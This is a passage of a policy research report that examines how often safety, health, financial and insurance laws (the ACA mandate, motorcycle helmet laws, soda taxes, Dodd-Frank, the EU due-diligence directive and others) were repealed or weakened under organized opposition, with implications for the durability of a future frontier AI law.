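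The actual effect seems to have been near or below the bottom of that range. *The role of nonfinancial factors* (Hong and Hopkins, 2026), an evidence review written for the same budget office by two of its employees, concluded that the mandate had raised coverage only slightly and by much less than the office had projected. People responded more to the certain, immediate cost of a premium than to a later penalty that the government might not enforce.

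Some other results look larger. *Changes in Coverage and Cost-Related Delays in Care for Latino Individuals* reports that the share of adults without insurance rose from 12.3% in 2016–2018 to 15.0% in 2019. If the end of the penalty had caused the whole increase, it would have added about 5 million uninsured adults, more than the budget office predicted for that year. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of ending the penalty from that of other changes, including the survey's new questionnaire in 2019.

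Aparna Soni of American University made a better comparison, between states that had their own mandates in 2019 and states that did not, leaving out people with very low or very high incomes. Where no mandate applied, the likelihood of becoming newly uninsured rose by 24%. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 people would otherwise have lost their insurance that year, about 6 would have lost it instead.

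The economist Matthew Fiedler, in work summarized by Brookings, found that the mandate had caused "substantial increases" in coverage. He studied people who earned too much to receive the law's subsidies, because the subsidies could not explain a change in their coverage. His conclusion may be closer to Hong and Hopkins's than it sounds. They use "very small" for anything under one percentage point, and one point would be 2.7 million of the roughly 270 million Americans under 65.

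These estimates help show how much of the law's effect Congress removed. In 2011, the budget office expected the whole law to reduce the number of uninsured people by about 34 million in 2021. The predicted loss of 13 million is 38% of that, and the revised figure of 8.5 million is 25%. If the true effect was under 3 million, the share was below 10%. These shares are rough because the forecasts cover different years, but none is close to half. The Affordable Care Act therefore counts as weakened, although the mandate scored alone counts as reversed.

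### State mandates and a third Supreme Court case

The tax act did not override state mandates, so states could still impose their own. Massachusetts already had one, and New Jersey, Vermont and the District of Columbia soon passed theirs, followed by California and Rhode Island. About one American in six now lives under a state or local mandate, although Vermont's has no fine. The new laws restored part of what Congress had removed, much as Canada's federal fuel charge replaced the carbon prices that provinces had repealed.

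Setting the penalty to zero also put the rest of the law at risk. Texas and other states argued that a mandate with no penalty raised no revenue, so Congress's power to tax could no longer justify it, and that the rest of the law could not stand without the mandate. A federal judge in Texas agreed in 2018. In June 2021, the Supreme Court dismissed the case 7 to 2 because the challengers had no standing to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Dismisses Challenge to the Affordable Care Act* (2021). The justices did not decide whether the mandate was constitutional.

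### What else Congress removed

Congress had begun removing smaller provisions within nine months of passing the law. The table shows the main repeals on the Congressional Research Service's list, which runs to June 2018 and may be incomplete. It also includes three taxes that Congress repealed in December 2019 (Journal of Accountancy, 2019).

| Date | What Congress removed | Did it ever take effect? |
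|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | A duty on state Medicaid programs to exclude certain providers, such as those with unpaid debts to the program | No |
| April 2011 | The requirement to file a tax form for vendors paid more than $600 | No |
| April 2011 | Vouchers that let some employees buy marketplace insurance with their employer's money | No |
| January 2013 | A voluntary insurance program for long-term care | No |
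| April 2014 | A cap on deductibles in small employers' health plans | Briefly |
| November 2015 | Automatic enrollment in health plans at large employers | No |
| December 2017 | The penalty for going uninsured, from 2019 | Yes |
| February 2018 | A board with power to limit Medicare spending | No |
| December 2019 | The "Cadillac tax" on expensive employer health plans | No |
| December 2019 | A tax on medical devices | Yes, until a suspension in 2016 |
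| December 2019 | An annual fee on health insurers | Yes, in some years |

Seven of the 11 provisions never took effect, so they had not gained beneficiaries who would defend them. Some also had powerful opponents. The Cadillac tax was due to start in 2018, but Congress postponed it to 2020 and then to 2022 before repealing it.

Obama signed the first six of these repeals, so the list is a poor measure of how well the law's opponents did. Even after Republicans had won the presidency, many Democrats welcomed the repeal of the three taxes in 2019. The spending bill that repealed them passed the House by 297 to 120 and the Senate by 71 to 23.

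Congress weakened other parts of the law by cutting their funding. Four laws between 2012 and 2018 cut a public health fund by a total of nearly $12 billion. Congress also withdrew $2.6 billion of the $6 billion it had provided to start nonprofit insurers, and in January 2013 it cancelled 90% of what was still unspent.

### The changes of 2025

Eight years after the repeal drive failed, Congress made deeper cuts to the law's Medicaid expansion. The budget act of July 2025 requires certain adults on Medicaid to show that they work or do other approved activities, a rule due to apply nationwide by 2027. From January 2027, states must also check the eligibility of people covered by the expansion every six months instead of once a year.

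Hong and Hopkins report that the budget office expects 5.7 million people to lose coverage in 2034 because of the work requirement. Nearly half of them, 2.8 million, would meet the requirement or qualify for an exception but lose coverage because of the extra paperwork. The office also expects about 10% of people in the expansion to lose coverage after their first six-month check, mostly for procedural reasons.

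Only two states have tried work requirements, so the evidence behind these forecasts is limited. Arkansas ran one from June 2018 to April 2019, and researchers estimated that it reduced Medicaid and marketplace coverage among people aged 30 to 49 by more than 10 percentage points. Georgia offered new coverage with a work requirement in 2023 and expected 25,000 people in the first year, but enrolled 4,300.

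In 2024, the budget office expected the expansion to cover an average of 13.5 million adults a year over the following decade. A loss of 5.7 million would be about two-fifths of that, although the two figures come from different forecasts and some people who lose Medicaid will find other insurance. On these numbers, the 2025 act will reduce coverage much more than the end of the mandate penalty did, but the expansion remains in law.

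Extra marketplace subsidies also lapsed at the end of 2025. Congress had added them in 2021 with an expiry date, so subsidies returned to roughly their original terms. The lapse made insurance less affordable but did not reverse any part of the 2010 law.

### Ragusa's forecast after 16 years

Ragusa's forecast on LegBranch in August 2010 depended on the next two elections. That November, Republicans won the House and Democrats kept the Senate. This was his first scenario, for which he estimated a 52% chance that Congress would repeal at least one provision in 2011–12.

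It did so in April 2011, and by the end of that Congress it had also repealed the vouchers and the long-term care program. So the event he was forecasting happened, but one outcome is little evidence of whether 52% was the right figure. His 69% scenario never applied, because Obama won re-election in 2012 and Democrats held the Senate, but the Congress of 2013–14 still repealed the cap on deductibles.

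Each of the first five Congresses after the one that passed the law repealed at least one provision. If each had a 69% chance of doing so, the highest figure Ragusa gave, the chance of all five doing so would have been about 16%. At 52%, it would have been about 4%. His figures may have been too low for such a large law, although he estimated them for particular Congresses, not the whole decade. The Democrats' own talk of repealing the tax-form rule was also a good reason to estimate a chance above the model's 52% for the first of these Congresses.

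Ragusa's broader judgments have proved more accurate. He thought Congress was unlikely to repeal the entire law, and it hasn't. He also expected the law to be in the greatest danger about a decade after passage. The first repeals came sooner, but they affected only three or four of roughly 1,300 provisions. The more important losses came in the law's eighth, tenth and sixteenth years.

### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

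Mayhew and Yan's list omits the law that opponents defeated fastest. President Reagan signed it in July 1988, and it was the largest expansion of benefits since the creation of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. It made nearly all hospital care free after a patient's first day in the hospital each year, limited what patients paid for doctors, and added coverage of prescription drugs.

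Reagan had insisted that beneficiaries pay for the new Medicare coverage through an income-based surtax, according to National Journal's *Remember `Catastrophic'* (2002). The surtax was due to raise two-thirds of the money, and a $4 monthly premium from everyone in the program the rest. About 40% of Medicare beneficiaries paid federal income tax and would therefore owe the surtax, which ranged from $22 to $800 a year for a single person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some* (1989). A couple could owe up to $1,600.

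Moon's *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* reported that the 70% of beneficiaries with the lowest incomes would have paid less for their care overall. But the gains were hard to see in advance. Fewer than 500,000 of the 33 million people on Medicare spent more than 60 days in the hospital each year, and most of the drug coverage had not begun. Better-off retirees, who could already see what they would owe, led protests across the country.

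The House voted to repeal everything, while the Senate wanted to keep the hospital coverage and some other benefits (Los Angeles Times, *Conferees Agree to Catastrophic Care’s Repeal*). The final bill abolished the act's Medicare provisions (House of Representatives, *Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Repeal Act of 1989*, 1989). A new protection for married couples survived because it was part of Medicaid. It let one spouse keep more of the couple's income and savings when the other entered a nursing home.

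Repeal was expensive for the people the act would have helped most. A patient who spent 90 days in the hospital in 1990 would owe more than $4,500, compared with $560 under the 1989 rules. Even retirees who stayed healthy would pay more for private insurance to cover what Medicare didn't. The average premium was due to rise from about $59 to $69 a month, mostly because of the repeal.

The Affordable Care Act, by contrast, got much of its money from higher earners, health care companies and cuts to other federal spending, so most people who gained insurance were not the ones funding it. When the law imposed a visible cost on an organized group or the public, as with the device tax and the mandate penalty, Congress often removed that cost and kept the benefits.

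### Scoring the campaigns

| Measure | Outcome by December 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteenth Amendment | Repealed after almost 14 years in force | Fully repealed |
| Section 14(b) of Taft–Hartley | In force for 79 years | Intact |
| Affordable Care Act | Main parts in force after 16 years, several provisions gone | Weakened |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | Main benefits repealed within 18 months | Weakened enough to count as reversed |

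Of the three laws targeted by the repeal drives that Mayhew and Yan identified, one was fully repealed and another lost an important provision but kept its core. Adding the 1988 Medicare act would raise the reversals from one in three to two in four, but that would mean choosing a case because its opponents won.

Yearly rates are no more reliable with so few cases. The three measures were in force for a combined total of about 110 years, which gives a repeal rate of 0.9% a year. Section 14(b) accounts for 79 of those years, and without it the rate would be more than 3%.

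The Affordable Care Act survived the loss of a whole insurance program, three taxes and its best-known penalty because hundreds of other provisions remained. A frontier AI law is likely to be far shorter. If it had only three main duties, enforced by a fine, a single amendment setting the fine to zero could remove most of its effect.

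## How have safety, health and financial rules fared against organized opposition?

Of the 47 US states that required all motorcyclists to wear helmets in 1975, 35 have dropped the requirement at least once. Local soda taxes have been repealed much less often, although the beverage industry fought them hard. Of the eight cities and counties that had adopted one by the end of 2017, only Cook County, Illinois, had repealed it by 2025.

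Safety, health and financial rules resemble AI safety laws more closely than a health insurance program does, because they impose burdens on identifiable firms or users to prevent harm. There are also few enough helmet laws and soda taxes that a researcher can follow every one from adoption, including those that survived.

### The federal penalty behind helmet laws

In 1965, no US state required motorcyclists to wear helmets. The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set standards for state safety programs, and a 1967 standard called for universal helmet laws, which cover riders of every age. Livingston's *A Case for Helmet Use* reports that states that refused risked losing 10% of their federal highway-construction money and all of their federal highway-safety money. By 1975, 47 states had a universal law.

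California, Illinois and Utah did not. In 1975, the secretary of transportation began proceedings that could have cost them the money, and Congress reacted by removing the penalty in 1976. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas*, list the dates of every state's law. By those dates, 26 states had dropped universal coverage by the end of 1978, and three more did so by 1983. (The study's summary puts the total at 28, but only 29 fits the number of laws in force in 1992.)

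| Date | States with a universal helmet law |
|---|---|
| End of 1975, with the federal penalty | 47 |
| End of 1978 | 21 |
| End of 1983 | 19 |
| End of 1992 | 25 |
| January 2008 | 20 |
| July 2025 | 17 |

The 26 repeals of 1976–78 came over about 98 law-years, a rate of 27% a year. Since the start of 1984, there have been nine repeals over roughly 870 law-years, or 1% a year. Six states repealed their laws between 1997 and 2003, followed by Michigan in 2012, Missouri in 2020 and Nebraska in 2024. The average since 1976 is 3.6% a year, but the rate was much higher in the first three years and has been much lower over the last forty.

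Age probably had little to do with the repeals between 1976 and 1983, even though the median repealed law was almost ten years old, about the age at which Ragusa found that landmark federal laws are most at risk. Most states had passed their laws between 1967 and 1969 under the same federal pressure, and Congress removed that pressure from all of them at once.

### How riders' groups won

*Fact and Fiction Regarding Motorcycle Helmet Use* attributes Congress's reversal largely to lobbying by motorcycle groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* (2008) adds that the government was about to enforce the penalty for the first time. Riders' groups then campaigned in the states, and Jones and Bayer's *Paternalism and its discontents* credits them with many of the repeals there.

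These groups disagreed about whether helmets work. The American Motorcyclist Association encouraged riders to wear them and accepted laws for minors, but held that adults should decide for themselves. The Motorcycle Riders Foundation and several chapters of ABATE (in some states, "American Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments") argued that helmets restricted sight and hearing and could injure the neck. Congress's auditor reviewed dozens of studies in 1991 and found no support for these claims. Both camps argued mainly from personal liberty, so evidence about safety did not settle the dispute.

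The motorcyclists who opposed universal helmet laws won without majority support. In a federal survey, 81% of people who traveled in motor vehicles favored these laws, as did 51% of the motorcyclists among them. Riders who objected had a much stronger reason than drivers who approved to attend hearings and write to legislators. Manufacturers were not behind the campaign. Livingston noted that all the major ones endorsed helmet use.

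Congress tried again in 1991 with weaker incentives. It offered grants to states that had both helmet and seat-belt laws, and it required states without them to move some highway money into safety programs, though they would still keep the money. After that, only Maryland adopted a universal helmet law. Congress dropped the requirement in 1995, and Arkansas and Texas repealed their universal helmet laws two years later.

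### Helmet laws for young riders only

Between 1976 and 1983, 29 states ended or narrowed their motorcycle helmet requirements, but only seven ended them for everyone. One of the seven was Nebraska, which had never enforced its law. Rhode Island kept the requirement only for passengers. The other 21 kept it for young riders, usually those under 18, and a few also kept it for beginners or passengers.

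A helmet law narrowed to teenagers counts as reversed, rather than weakened, only if it has lost most of its effect. The evidence suggests that these laws did lose most of it. In the studies that Congress's auditor reviewed, 92–100% of riders wore helmets under universal laws, compared with 42–59% where a state had a limited law or none. Limited laws are hard to enforce because police cannot easily tell a rider's age from a distance. After Texas narrowed its law in 1997, helmet use among injured young riders fell by about 10 percentage points, although the law still applied to them.

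The difference in helmet use has since become smaller. In 2023, 94% of riders wore helmets in states with universal laws, compared with 72% elsewhere, according to *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025) by IIHS, a research group funded by insurers. Repeal may therefore remove less of a law's benefit today than it did in the 1970s. The difference is larger among motorcyclists who died. In 2024, 48% of those who died in states without universal laws had no helmet on, compared with 11% in states with such laws, according to the GHSA, which represents state highway-safety offices.

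### Deaths after repeal

US motorcycle deaths rose 46% between 1976 and 1979, from 3,312 to 4,850. Deaths per registered motorcycle rose less, by about 36%, because the number of motorcycles also grew. Both figures combine states that repealed their helmet laws with states that kept them.

Comparisons within a single state are more informative, and the repeated changes in these laws have made many of them possible. The auditor's review covered 20 studies of death rates, most of which found rates 20–40% lower while a universal law was in force. Several followed a state through both adoption and repeal, and found that deaths rose after repeal by about as much as they had fallen after adoption. The IIHS has compiled later results:

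| State | Change to the universal law | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Restored, 1989 | −12% |
| California | Adopted, 1992 | −38% |
| Arkansas | Repealed, 1997 | +21% |
| Texas | Repealed, 1997 | +31% |
| Kentucky | Repealed, 1998 | +50% |
| Louisiana | Repealed, 1999 | +100% |
| Florida | Repealed, 2000 | +25% per registered motorcycle |
| Michigan | Repealed, 2012 | No change |

Some of these percentages are based on very few deaths. In Arkansas, 19 motorcycle operators died in 1996 and 23 in 1998, so the 21% increase is four deaths. The Texas figure is more reliable because it is based on more deaths, which rose from 101 to 132. Michigan recorded more head injuries even though deaths did not change.

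A study of Texas's 1989 restoration of its helmet law offers stronger evidence that helmets caused the difference. After adjusting for the long-term decline in motorcycle deaths, it found that total deaths fell by 13% and deaths from head injuries fell by 57%. Better roads or fewer riders would not have reduced deaths from head injuries so much more than other deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimates that the lack of universal helmet laws led to more than 22,000 deaths between 1976 and 2022, or 11% of all motorcyclist deaths in those years. The estimate includes states that never had a universal law, so repeal does not account for all of these deaths.

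### States that restored their helmet laws

Six of the 29 states restored universal coverage: Louisiana in 1982; Nebraska, Oregon and Texas in 1989; Washington in 1990; and Maryland in 1992. Louisiana took about five years and the others 11 to 13. California adopted its first universal law in 1992, so seven states in all gained universal laws between 1982 and 1992.

Four of the six states that restored their laws still have universal coverage. Texas repealed its law again after eight years and Nebraska after 35. Louisiana also repealed its law again, in 1999. Deaths doubled, and the state restored the law a second time in 2004. Twelve of the 47 laws in force in 1975 have lasted without a break.

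States restored their laws more readily while the federal penalty applied. Michigan, Oklahoma and Kansas each dropped their universal helmet requirements between 1968 and 1970, and all three had restored them by 1975. Illinois, the fourth state to lose its law in that period, did not restore it because the state supreme court had ruled it unconstitutional.

### Soda taxes

Berkeley, California, began taxing sugary drinks in 2015. By August 2017, Albany and Oakland in California, Philadelphia, Boulder in Colorado, and Cook County had done the same (BCLP, *Cook County Retailers Cheer Repeal of Soda Tax That Spurred Class-Action Lawsuits*, 2017, and other reports from that year). San Francisco and Seattle had also approved taxes that would begin in 2018.

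All eight taxes faced a well-funded opponent, the beverage industry. Early defeats surprised the industry, but it soon recruited trade associations and convenience stores and directed campaign contributions to important lawmakers, according to Medical Xpress (2017). It also defeated some proposed taxes. Voters in Santa Fe, New Mexico, rejected one in May 2017 after industry lobbying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What soda-tax showdown in Chicago area might mean for Philly* (2017).

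Cook County, which includes Chicago, narrowly approved a tax of one cent per ounce on sweetened beverages in November 2016. The tax began on August 2, 2017, and added 68 cents to the price of a two-liter bottle. The American Beverage Association funded an opposition group called the Can the Tax Coalition, according to diaTribe's *Illinois' Cook County (Including Chicago) Votes to Repeal Tax on Sweetened Beverages*. The association and local store owners spent millions of dollars on television advertising. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, paid for an equally expensive campaign to defend the tax, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Chicago Just Repealed Its Brand New Soda Tax* (2017).

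Money alone therefore does not explain the result. The tax was also easy to attack. It applied to drinks with no calories, which made it look less like a health measure, and shoppers could avoid it by driving to a neighboring county or to Indiana. Retailers showed that they were also losing sales of other groceries, according to Progressive Grocer's *Cook County Beverage Tax Repealed*. In October, one commissioner announced a change of vote and others followed. The board voted 15–2 for repeal, and the tax ended on December 1 after four months, leaving a gap of about $200 million a year in the county's budget.

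The other seven taxes were still in force in 2025. One repeal in about 60 combined years in force is a repeal rate of 1.6% a year, but with only one repeal, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from far below 1% to about 9%. The result is still useful because every tax in the set had the same organized opponent, which is not true of helmet laws or federal programs.

The soda industry had more success in stopping new taxes. Michigan barred local soda taxes in 2017, and Arizona, California and Washington did so in 2018. None of these laws overturned a tax already in place, because Michigan and Arizona had none and California and Washington exempted existing city taxes. In California, the industry had collected signatures for a ballot measure that would have made all local taxes harder to raise, and it withdrew the measure when legislators agreed to ban new soda taxes until 2031.

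The four state laws therefore overrode no existing soda taxes, but they blocked new ones. A funder who had backed Berkeley's campaign in the hope that dozens of cities would copy it would have lost much of the expected benefit, even though Berkeley's tax survived. California's ban later weakened when a state court struck down its main penalty in 2023, and voters in Santa Cruz approved a new soda tax the next year.

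### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, most American drivers did not wear seat belts. Carmakers had fitted reminder buzzers, but drivers silenced them by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal auto-safety regulator, responded by requiring an ignition interlock in all new 1974-model cars from August 15, 1973. The interlock stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had sat down and then pulled out or fastened their belts. The National Research Council's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that regulators hoped requiring these steps in order would defeat the usual tricks.

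Drivers were furious, and thousands wrote to Congress. In October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect, Congress ended it in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*. The act strengthened auto safety in other ways, making manufacturers repair certain defects free of charge and requiring safety standards for school buses. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), President Ford presented the act as a renewed commitment to highway safety and noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before.

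Congress also prevented the regulator from trying again. The U.S. Code (2009) still contained the 1974 ban, which barred any safety standard from requiring an interlock or even letting a carmaker use one to comply. It also limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. In 2012, Congress lifted the buzzer limit and let carmakers use interlocks to comply, but NHTSA still cannot require interlocks.

The interlock rule counts as fully repealed. Nothing else served its purpose for about a decade, until states began requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984.

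### New Zealand's smokefree generation

New Zealand's parliament passed a tobacco law in December 2022 under a Labour government. Its three main measures would have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from 6,000 to 600, removed 95% of the nicotine from cigarettes, and banned sales to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. The sales ban would have raised the minimum age for buying cigarettes by a year every year, until nobody could legally buy them.

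The center-right National Party took office after New Zealand's 2023 election. Its coalition agreement with New Zealand First and the libertarian party ACT included repealing the smokefree generation law, as The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, reported. The government put repeal in its plan for its first 100 days and used urgency, a procedure that shortens parliamentary debate. Parliament passed the repeal bill on February 28, 2024, according to RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024).

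New Zealand repealed the law 14 months after enacting it, before any of its three parts took effect, so it produced no direct benefit. The parts were due to start in 2024, 2025 and 2027, according to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill*. The law's sponsors had scheduled every start date after the next election.

Ministers argued that existing policies would keep reducing smoking. Researchers at the University of Otago warned that repeal would lead to thousands of preventable deaths. *New Zealand's world-first smokefree legislation 'goes up in smoke'*, a journal article, attributes the repeal to both the coalition's political aims and interference by the tobacco industry. The coalition agreement is clear evidence of those aims, but the industry's influence over it is harder to establish.

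Other jurisdictions have adopted smokefree-generation policies since New Zealand's repeal, according to the Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group. However, Malaysia shelved a similar proposal, and The Examination suggested that the repeal could make it harder to pass one in Britain. A repealed law can still be useful as a model for other countries, although a funder would find that value hard to measure.

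### Dodd–Frank

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in July 2010 after the financial crisis. Among other things, the law required closer supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, which had to hold more capital, pass regular stress tests and plan for their own failure. Banks lobbied against the law from the start, and many Republicans promised to repeal it. In June 2017, the House passed a bill that would have undone much of the law, but the Senate never voted on it.

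Congress instead passed a narrower act, which President Trump signed on May 24, 2018, almost eight years after Dodd–Frank. The House passed it 258–159 and the Senate 67–31, with substantial support from both parties, according to Woodall, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*.

The act's most important change raised the asset threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempt immediately. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion became exempt 18 months later, unless the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept some of the standards for them. The main beneficiaries were community banks with $10 billion or less, according to Arnold & Porter (2018), a law firm. Many of these gained simpler capital requirements and an exemption from the Volcker rule,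 which limits banks' trading for their own profit.

The 2018 act kept the largest banks under Dodd–Frank's stricter standards. It also kept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd–Frank had created, and the government's power to wind down a large financial firm that is failing. Cleary Gottlieb's *Regulatory Relief Act* (2018), a law firm's memo to its clients, concluded that the act left the "architecture and core features" of Dodd–Frank intact. Critics saw the act as a gift to profitable banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (2018).

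The new threshold still had consequences. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets and was among the banks whose supervision the 2018 act had relaxed, failed in March 2023. Its managers had taken a large risk on interest rates, and stricter rules might not have saved it, but the failure was serious enough that the government guaranteed all its deposits.

Opponents have also continued to attack the consumer bureau. Congress cut the limit on its funding by nearly half in July 2025, and the second Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff. After 16 years, Dodd–Frank counts as weakened, some parts much more than others.

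### The EU's due-diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find. It entered into force on July 25, 2024, but companies had no duties under it until each member state had written it into national law.

Seven months later, on February 26, 2025, the European Commission proposed cutting the directive back, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026). The proposal was part of an "omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The Commission later used another omnibus for the EU AI Act. Business groups and the oil company ExxonMobil had lobbied against the directive. In May 2025, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and France's president, Emmanuel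 Macron, called for abolishing it.

The EU first passed a quick "Stop-the-Clock" directive, which postponed the deadlines by a year while lawmakers argued about the content. The European Parliament then approved the main revision in December 2025, and the member states approved it in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The revision took effect on March 18, 2026, less than 20 months after the original directive entered into force.

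| Feature | Directive of 2024 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | At least 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| First duties for companies | July 2027 for the largest, July 2029 for the smallest | July 2029 for all |
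| Climate transition plans | Required | Not required |
| Right to sue | Common EU rules on liability | No EU-wide rules |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | No more than 3% |

Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* sets out the thresholds and both postponements, and CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus I Directive comes into force* describes how the revision removed climate plans and common liability rules. The new size limits match those for the first group of companies under the original timetable, so the revision removed the two groups that were due to join later. It also delayed the first group by two years.

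It is a close call whether the revision removed most of the directive's intended effect. It probably did if measured by the number of companies covered, because mid-sized firms far outnumber very large ones. But the companies still covered have the longest supply chains, and they still have to investigate them. The loss of common liability rules may matter more than the higher thresholds, since victims will depend on national law to sue.

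For now, the law is better coded as weakened. A review clause requires the EU to consider widening its scope again later, but does not require the EU to widen it. No company has to comply until July 2029, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update*, so opponents have more than two years to seek further cuts before then.

### Abolition and narrower scope

| Rule | Main opponents | Time to the change | Code | Later restoration |
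|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet laws in 29 states, 1976–83 | Riders' groups | Median of about ten years | 7 fully repealed, 22 weakened enough to count as reversed | 6 states, 4 of which still have the law |
| Cook County soda tax | Beverage industry and retailers | 11 months after passage | Fully repealed | None |
| Seat-belt interlock | Car drivers | 14 months after it took effect | Fully repealed | None; states later required belt use |
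| New Zealand tobacco law | Three coalition parties; researchers also blame the tobacco industry | 14 months after passage | Fully repealed | None |
| Dodd–Frank | Banks | Almost eight years | Weakened | None |
| EU due-diligence directive | Business groups and national leaders | 20 months after entry into force | Weakened | None |

The interlock and the New Zealand law are well known because they were reversed so quickly. They show how fast a reversal can happen, but only helmet laws and soda taxes can be used to estimate how often reversals happen.

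If every repeal is counted, laws were narrowed more often than abolished. Of the 38 helmet-law repeals, seven ended the requirement entirely and 31 changed who had to comply. All nine since 1997 kept the requirement for some riders. Helmet laws dominate any total, so counting each policy once is fairer. By that count, three of the six policies were abolished, while helmet laws, Dodd–Frank and the EU directive mostly lost coverage or duties, or were delayed.

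Amendments that narrowed a law's coverage had very different effects. Limiting helmet laws to riders under 18 or 21 exempted most riders, and helmet use fell almost as far as it would have with no law. Raising the bank threshold to $250 billion exempted many banks but still covered the largest ones, whose failure Congress feared most. The effect of such an amendment depends on how much of the danger the law still covers. If a frontier AI law applied to six developers and an amendment exempted the three smallest, the law might lose little of its effect. An amendment that exempted models used only inside the company that built them would leave all six developers covered, but could exempt the systems that most worried the law's sponsors.

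## What makes a law more likely to be undone?

Most of the reversed laws described above imposed a cost that ordinary people could see, and few had organized beneficiaries to defend them. Both patterns have exceptions. Washington's voters kept a carbon price that opponents blamed for expensive gasoline, and in 2025 Congress ended much of a clean-energy program that companies in many Republican districts wanted to keep.

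Political scientists have two main accounts of what happens after a law passes. In the first, the law creates supporters who defend it, so it becomes less likely to be undone over time. In the second, it also creates opponents, who may be better organized than its supporters.

### How laws create defenders

A law becomes harder to undo as it ages because people, companies and agencies adjust to it. This entrenchment results from policy feedback, meaning the law's effects on later politics. Social Security, the US public pension, is a standard example, because people who receive a pension or have paid into one for years will vote to protect it. A company that has already paid for new equipment and compliance staff saves less from repeal than it would have at the start, and it may want its competitors to face the same rules. Agencies also train staff and build routines around the program.

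In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that reforms last when they break up the old alliance of agencies, politicians and interest groups around a policy and give new groups a stake in the change.

A reform is less likely to be undone when it weakens its opponents and wins over other companies, as airline deregulation did. Until 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress removed those controls and later abolished the board. *Creating Competitive Markets* (Landy and Levin, 2007) argues that abolishing an agency removes a place where the losers could try to reverse the reform. Competition also destroyed Pan Am and Eastern, which had more political influence than commercial strength, while low-cost airlines such as Southwest grew. United and Delta came to prefer the new system. When United later sought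 a government-backed loan, it failed to get one despite the help of the Speaker of the House, whose district included its headquarters.

The 1996 farm law had the opposite result. Congress meant to end subsidies for major crops, but it left the Department of Agriculture and the farm lobbies in place, and in 2002 it reinstated price subsidies. But farmers kept the greater freedom to choose crops that the law had given them, and Patashnik called the reform a "mixed case".

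*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that most of the reforms in Patashnik's book lost much of their effect. Congress often left a reform in place but added new policies that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls smothering. Kelman had helped lead one of the reforms, a change to government purchasing, and agreed with Patashnik's mixed verdict on its future. The book does not provide a base rate, because Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public without powerful groups behind them. Under the defenders account, these laws should be the weakest.

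### How laws create enemies

Patashnik later gave more weight to opponents. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), he argued that scholars had based the defenders account on programs from a less polarized period. Conservatives did not campaign to repeal Medicare after it passed, for example, but they fought the Affordable Care Act for a decade.

Patashnik's book *Countermobilization* (2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or threaten arrangements that people value. Patashnik uses "backlash" to mean widely noticed resistance to a change in policy. Opponents need a motive, the means to organize, and a political opportunity, such as a party that expects to gain from the fight.

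Opponents of the Affordable Care Act had all of these. In an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), Patashnik listed the motives: the insurance mandate, new taxes, cancelled insurance plans and fears about Medicare. Older people and health care providers were already organized. Republicans had an opportunity because the law was the Democrats' main achievement, and they gained more than 60 House seats in 2010.

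Polarization makes campaigns to undo a law more likely and helps them last. Party leaders can unite their members by attacking the other party's law, and a party can keep campaigning after a single-issue group would have run out of money. Patashnik also blames cultural change and the growth of government into more areas of life.

His evidence that backlash has spread is 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. Most of the articles from the 1960s concerned civil rights, and by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. But the two years with the most articles were 1964 and 1966, before the parties were as far apart as they are now, so polarization cannot be necessary for backlash. Journalists may also have started using the word for disputes they would once have called opposition.

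*Countermobilization* also covers three cases that provoked little backlash: air traffic controllers, the bailout of failed savings and loan associations, and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. The welfare case is the most informative because Patashnik says that backlash is more likely when a policy helps people whom the public considers undeserving. Few groups attract less sympathy than people convicted of drug felonies, yet the change did not set off a sustained fight. This fits his theory that a motive alone is not enough to cause a backlash.

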